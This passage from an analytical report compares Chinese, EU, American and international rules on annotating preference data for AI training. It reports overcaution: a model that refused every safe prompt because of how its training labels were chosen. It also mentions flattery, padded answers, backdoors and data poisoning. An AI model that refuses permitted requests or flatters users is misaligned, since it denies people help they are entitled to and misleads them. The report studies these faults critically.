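Most of these checks work better with information that only the original developer has. Gipiškis and colleagues list missing documentation between organisations as a separate risk source, since the recipient may misunderstand a dataset's limitations. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has substantially better information or ability than others in the chain. They also want developers to report known risk factors to the companies that build on their models.

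By that principle, the developer would explain how it obtained the preferences, and the customer would test what its own data did to them. Useful disclosures would include these:

| Disclosure | What the customer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Annotation guidelines, including rules for refusals | Tell an intended behaviour from a fault |
| Who the annotators were, and how the developer combined conflicting labels | Judge whose views the model may neglect |
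| Which models wrote or labelled training data | Avoid a teacher or judge with the same biases |
| Safety, refusal and sycophancy results by subject and language, with the test method | Confirm the starting point before fine-tuning |
| Effects of trial fine-tuning on harmless data, with settings | Choose a method and know where to look for damage |
| Notice of changes to the model and of its withdrawal | Repeat the tests and keep a way back |

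Developers have reasons to withhold some of this information, since guidelines are commercially valuable and a list of the subjects on which refusals break most easily would help people who want to break them. Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer may leave security weaknesses out of public documents, especially if auditors can see the omitted details. The developer could also give customers those details in confidence.

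The trial fine-tuning would probably be the most valuable item for its cost. The developer could run it once and publish the settings that did the least damage, which each customer now has to find alone. The annotation guidelines matter most after something has gone wrong. A garden centre that finds its chatbot praising customers' mistakes can measure the flattery, but without the guidelines it can't tell whether the original annotators were instructed to reward flattery or did so against instructions.

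## Meeting the laws and standards on annotation

A business that uses another company's chatbot can learn how the original annotators worked only from what the developer discloses, unless the law requires the developer to keep records or follow a set procedure. China has the most specific rules of this kind. European Union law covers annotation in detail only for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and the main American guidance is voluntary. These rules and guidance mostly cover how companies produce, check and record labels, and none of them limits how heavily a company may train a model on those labels.

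### China's binding rule and its two standards

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 8, a provider that uses people to label data must write "clear, specific, and feasible tagging rules", assess the quality of the labels with spot checks, and train and supervise the people doing the work. (Another translation, in the digital-law database CYRILLA, has "labeling" where this one has "tagging".)

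The Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through software interfaces. They do not cover models that a company or university develops but does not offer to that public. Providers must explain their annotation rules to inspectors on request. Where no other law sets the penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

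Article 8 is a single sentence, and most of the practical detail is in two national standards, both in effect since 1 November 2025. GB/T 45674-2025 deals only with annotation. Its full text is *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). GB/T 45654-2025 covers generative AI services as a whole and repeats the main annotation rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

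The State Administration for Market Regulation's catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), lists GB/T 45674 as a recommended standard, which the "T" in its number also indicates. A company therefore does not break the law merely by departing from it. But services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can use GB/T 45654 for registration and testing. A provider that ignored both standards would probably struggle to show that it complied with Article 8.

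Companies that have to follow the standards helped to write them. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security worked on both standards, and DeepSeek worked on GB/T 45654. Their involvement probably made the requirements more practical, and perhaps less demanding.

GB/T 45674 covers RLHF. It defines preference annotation as scoring or ranking different answers to the same prompt, and notes that reinforcement learning then makes answers like the rejected ones less likely. The definition of annotation includes labels from automated tools, so AI feedback probably counts too. Users' thumbs-up clicks probably don't count, because the standard defines annotators as people who take on annotation tasks. If they don't, the standard's training and review rules do not cover the kind of signal that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in April 2025.

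### From the 2024 draft to the final text

CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a translation of a draft of GB/T 45674 from April 2024. When CSET published it in October 2025, it had not seen a public copy of the final version. The final Chinese text differs from the draft in several ways:

| Subject | 2024 draft | Final standard |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labels | Should make up at least 30% of fine-tuning labels | Should make up at least 3% of all labels |
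| Roles within one task | Nobody may hold more than one | The person who labels may not also review |
| Manual checks on a batch | Done by reviewers | Done by randomly chosen annotators who did not work on that batch |
| Retraining | At regular intervals | At regular intervals or after a major change in the guidelines |
| Annotation platform | Preferably Chinese-made | No preference |

The largest change is in the recommended share of safety labels, which fell from 30% in the draft to 3% in the final text. For a fine-tuning dataset of 50,000 labels, this reduces the number of safety labels from 15,000 to 1,500. However, the final text also recommends at least 200 safety labels for each type of risk. GB/T 45654 lists 31 types, which makes 6,200 labels, more than 3% of any dataset with fewer than about 207,000 labels.

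Both figures are recommendations within a recommended standard. Assessors have to look at the share of safety labels, but a company does not need to reach a minimum share to pass. Dropping the 30% target may have done little harm, because OpenAI's model refused every safe prompt as a result of which answers annotators compared, and a quota does not affect that choice.

### Training, exams and separate roles

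Under GB/T 45674, the organisation running the work must train annotators in the guidelines, the software, quality checks, data security and typical safety problems. It must then examine them on relevant law, applying the guidelines and recognising risky content, and only those who pass may start. Anyone who fails a later exam loses permission to work, at least temporarily.

Retraining annotators after a major change in the guidelines is sensible, since some would otherwise keep applying the old version. But the standard sets no pass mark and lets the organisation write the questions. An exam on contested cases could select people who already agree with the examiners, as with OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT.

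The standard divides the work among four roles. One person makes the label, a reviewer checks it, an arbitrator settles disagreements, and a supervisor samples everyone's work and watches for data leaks. An arbitrator who is not satisfied can discard the label or send it back, and the organisation must keep a record of the decision.

Arbitration works well when one annotator has misread an answer. When annotators disagree about values, arbitration replaces a split vote with one person's choice, and the reward model's training data no longer shows the disagreement. The standard does not expressly require the organisation to keep the original votes, and it sets no rules on which groups annotators should come from or how often they should agree.

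### Rules for functional and safety labels

Both Chinese standards distinguish functional labels, which teach a model to do a task, from safety labels, which teach it to avoid harmful answers. Each kind needs its own guidelines. Functional guidelines must lead annotators to true, accurate, objective and varied answers, and GB/T 45674 also requires them to include good and bad examples.

Reviewers of functional labels check whether answers are accurate, useful, up to date, logical and readable. The faults they look for include wordiness and attempts to answer unanswerable questions. Checking for these could counter the padding and false confidence that preference training tends to encourage. Another listed fault is a personal writing style that the task did not call for. Removing it makes answers more consistent, but could also make them more alike. The list does not include agreeing with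 a user who is wrong, although an inaccurate answer would still fail the accuracy check.

The examples in an appendix to GB/T 45674 show how hard it is to write a clean comparison. A user planning a trip to Beijing asks about the city, and the preferred answer is several paragraphs on its history and sights. The rejected answer was two bland but accurate sentences in the draft standard, but in the final version it tells the user to go to Nanjing instead. This makes the reason for the rejection much clearer, but the preferred answer is still many times longer. A reward model trained on pairs like this could learn to prefer long answers.

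In another example, a user requests pirated software and the refusal is the preferred answer. None of the appendix's pairs has a needless refusal as the rejected answer. A company that modelled its whole dataset on these examples could repeat OpenAI's mistake, because its reward model would be trained on no pairs in which a refusal is the rejected answer.

GB/T 45654 includes a test that should catch this fault before release. Testers give the model at least 300 questions that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. By OpenAI's own figures, its model trained on repaired human safety labels would fail the second part of this test, while its model trained with rule-based rewards would pass it.

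### Political content counts as safety

The 31 risks in GB/T 45654 include discrimination, breaches of privacy and the disclosure of trade secrets, which regulators in many countries would recognise. They also include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image". CSET says that the draft annotation standard treated censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. When it translated the February 2024 document on which GB/T 45654 is based, CSET said that some of the risks are widely recognised internationally, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet.

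These requirements can make a preference label record the state's preference instead of the annotator's. Suppose an annotator compares two answers about a political event, and the more informative one presents the government unfavourably. If the guidelines treat that answer as harmful to the national image, the annotator has to reject it, whatever they think of it. A foreign company that fine-tunes a Chinese model may inherit such preferences along with the model's refusals to help with weapons.

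A model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics, because the questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image and history, among other subjects. Annotators therefore have to supply or select acceptable answers on these subjects. Users may notice a slanted answer less easily than a refusal.

### Checks on each batch

For functional labels, people must examine a sample from every batch. If they find inaccurate content, it must be relabelled. If they find illegal or harmful content, the whole batch is void. Neither standard specifies the sample size, which greatly affects the chance of finding such content. If a batch of 10,000 labels contains ten illegal items, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 65% chance. Because finding illegal or harmful content voids the whole batch, the vendor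 has a reason to keep the sample small.

Safety labels are checked more closely than other labels. At least one reviewer has to approve each of them, and under GB/T 45674 a batch is void if more than 5% fail. In preference data, only the preferred answer has to be safe, because the rejected answer may be included to show the model what to avoid.

The 5% limit can reject the better of two batches. In a hypothetical case, 10% of the labels in each batch are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they can recognise.

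| | Errors reviewers can recognise | Share that fails review | Result | Errors left if the failures are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch with careless errors | 10% | 8% | Void | 2% |
| Batch where half the errors come from the guidelines | 5% | 4% | Accepted | 6% |

The second batch passes with three times as many errors left in it, because its reviewers follow the same faulty guidelines as its annotators. The rule still gives vendors a strong reason to prevent carelessness. An outside audit that did not rely on the vendor's guidelines could catch the errors those guidelines cause.

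The rules on corrections are among the most useful in the standard, because they help a developer trace a dishonest annotator's work. For each corrected label, the organisation must record the original and corrected versions, who made each one, and when.

### Platform security and users' data

The organisation must also assess its annotation platform for security flaws, log what users do, control who enters a shared workplace and secure the devices of people who work elsewhere. It must withdraw an annotator's access as soon as they leave. Providers should store safety labels separately, but assessors treat this as optional under GB/T 45654.

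The same standard requires providers to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hard to find without the trigger. GMT8 Press (2025) reports that China's internet regulator consulted in December 2025 on rules for human-like AI services. The rules would require providers to clean and label their training data and guard against poisoning and tampering.

Project Lily raised the question of whether users know that strangers may read their chats. Under GB/T 45654, providers must give users a way to keep what they type out of training. If this is a menu option, it must be no more than four clicks from the main screen. Providers must also tell users prominently that they collect this input for training.

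CECC's industry guide *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025) builds on GB/T 45674 and covers data from collection to deletion. Companies that buy labels can use it to inspect what they receive.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act is the closest European counterpart to China's Article 8. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training, validation and testing data properly, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". Providers must state what they assume the data measures, look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also describe their labelling procedures in the system's technical documentation.

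High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Suppose a company trains a recruitment assistant on recruiters' choices between two summaries of each applicant. Those choices are training data, so the company would have to examine whether they favour some groups. The requirement to state what the data measures is especially relevant to preference labels, since a recruiter may pick a summary because it is accurate, is short or confirms a first impression.

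These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment was in force. Once the duties apply, most providers of systems for the listed uses will assess their own compliance, and market surveillance authorities will be able to inspect their documents. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be protected against data poisoning where appropriate.

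An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 10 does not apply to the work of its annotators. Since 2 August 2025, its developer has had separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The developer must document how it trained the model, what it designed the model to optimise, where the data came from and how it selected the data. These duties cover RLHF only indirectly, because the Act does not name preference labels, annotation guidelines or reward models. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must also describe "alignment and fine-tuning" where applicable.

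The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Its documentation form calls for a description of the methods and resources developers used to annotate data. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show how they do so.

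Most of this information goes to regulators on request, and the public sees much less. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, but the official template organises the data by source, such as web crawls, licensed datasets or users. A reader could learn that a model was trained on users' data without learning how annotators judged it. Developers must also give some documentation to companies that build on their models, including the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated it. The garden centre could therefore expect a general account, but it has no clear right to the annotation guidelines. Developers of open-source models that do not pose systemic risk are exempt from providing documentation to regulators and to these companies, but they must still publish the summary.

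Fine-tuning rarely makes a company itself responsible for these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training on a few hundred preference labels uses far less than that.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, publishes the most relevant federal guidance, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It lists suggested actions for managing the risks of generative AI, and several apply to human feedback:

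- Document the instructions given to annotators, and the approach to RLHF.
- Assess the health and wellbeing of people exposed to violent or sexual material during training.
- Estimate bias and variation in "structured human feedback processes".
- Test suppliers for risks such as data poisoning and poor labour practices.
- Check that fine-tuning has not weakened a model's safety and security controls.

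The first suggestion would address much of the garden centre's problem if developers also shared the instructions with their customers. The third is narrower than it sounds, because structured feedback in NIST's guidance mainly means tests and consultations, such as having outsiders try to provoke bad answers before release. A developer could follow that guidance carefully without measuring bias in its preference labels.

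NIST's guidance gives no sample sizes, pass marks or rules on who may review whose work, partly because the working group behind it concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. NIST wrote it under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The guidance was voluntary from the start, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty from NIST. A private contract can still make it binding, and NIST suggests that buyers write quality and security standards into their agreements and reserve the right to evaluate a supplier's processes.

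### International standards and guidance on workers

The ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards covers data quality in machine learning. Part 4 gives guidance on how organisations should label training data and also covers reinforcement learning. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality over time. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers AI management as a whole and includes controls on the quality, origin and preparation of data.

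A company can hire an independent auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate shows that the company has a working system for managing risks, but not that a particular set of preference labels is accurate. All of these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

Neither Chinese standard contains rules on annotators' pay, working hours or mental health. The 2022 guidelines from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, fill part of this gap. They advise AI companies to pay annotators above the local living wage, run a pilot before the main project, choose suitable workers, test the instructions and give workers a regular way to ask questions. DeepMind worked with Partnership on AI to put the guidelines into practice.

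Several of these measures should also improve the labels. For example, annotators with a regular way to ask questions could report ambiguous rules. But no inspector checks whether vendors follow the guidelines, and a vendor that loses a contract to a cheaper rival has little reason to follow them.

The EU's Platform Work Directive may give some annotators stronger rights. It restricts automated monitoring and requires a human to decide whether to suspend someone's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers people in the EU who find work through digital platforms, so it does not help annotators in Kenya or the Philippines.

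### Enforcement and evidence

No regulator appears to have publicly penalised a company for poor annotation under any of these rules. In the EU, regulators cannot yet penalise breaches of Article 10, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. The complaints about the monitoring of annotators on Outlier are based on privacy law and have not led to a finding. In China, regulators may have ordered corrections privately, since inspectors must keep companies' commercial secrets confidential.

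CSET doubts that China can fully enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, given "the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in its AI industry. The assessment methods are also weak. Assessors examine at least ten sets of task records to check that different people labelled and reviewed the same work, but the records can list two names even if the second person never read the answers. Tests of the finished model are harder to satisfy with paperwork. GB/T 45654 requires at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more test questions to be free of all 31 risks. However, providers build the question banks themselves, and a model that flatters users or pads its answers can still pass.

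There also seems to be no published study of whether the annotation rules improve models. Comparing Chinese models from before and after November 2025 would not show whether they do, because developers changed much else in that time. A vendor could run a fairer test by randomly assigning batches to independent review or to a second look by the original annotator, then training a small reward model on each set. Outside specialists would have to judge the results. The test would cost much less than reviewing every safety label for years without knowing how much the review helps.

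### The rules by control

| Control | Who asks for it | Does it bind? | Who checks, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and exams | China's Article 8 (training); GB/T 45674 and 45654 (both) | Article 8 does; the standards are recommended | Chinese regulators can inspect providers; assessors read training and exam records |
| Separation of roles | GB/T 45674 and 45654 | Recommended | Assessors compare the names in task records |
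| Sampling and review | China's Article 8 (spot checks); GB/T 45674 and 45654 (checks on each batch and review of every safety label) | Article 8 does; the standards are recommended | Assessors read the logs of checks and corrections |
| Documentation | EU AI Act; Code of Practice; GB/T 45674 and 45654; NIST | The AI Act does, from December 2027 at the earliest for high-risk systems; the rest are voluntary or recommended | EU regulators can request documents; Chinese assessors read records; nobody checks for NIST |
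| Worker protection | Partnership on AI; NIST (wellbeing); Platform Work Directive | Only the directive, through national law | National authorities and courts for the directive; nobody for the others |
| Security | GB/T 45674 and 45654; EU AI Act (high-risk systems and models with systemic risk); NIST | The AI Act does, with the high-risk duties postponed; the rest are voluntary or recommended | Chinese assessors inspect platforms and logs; EU regulators can investigate; nobody checks for NIST |
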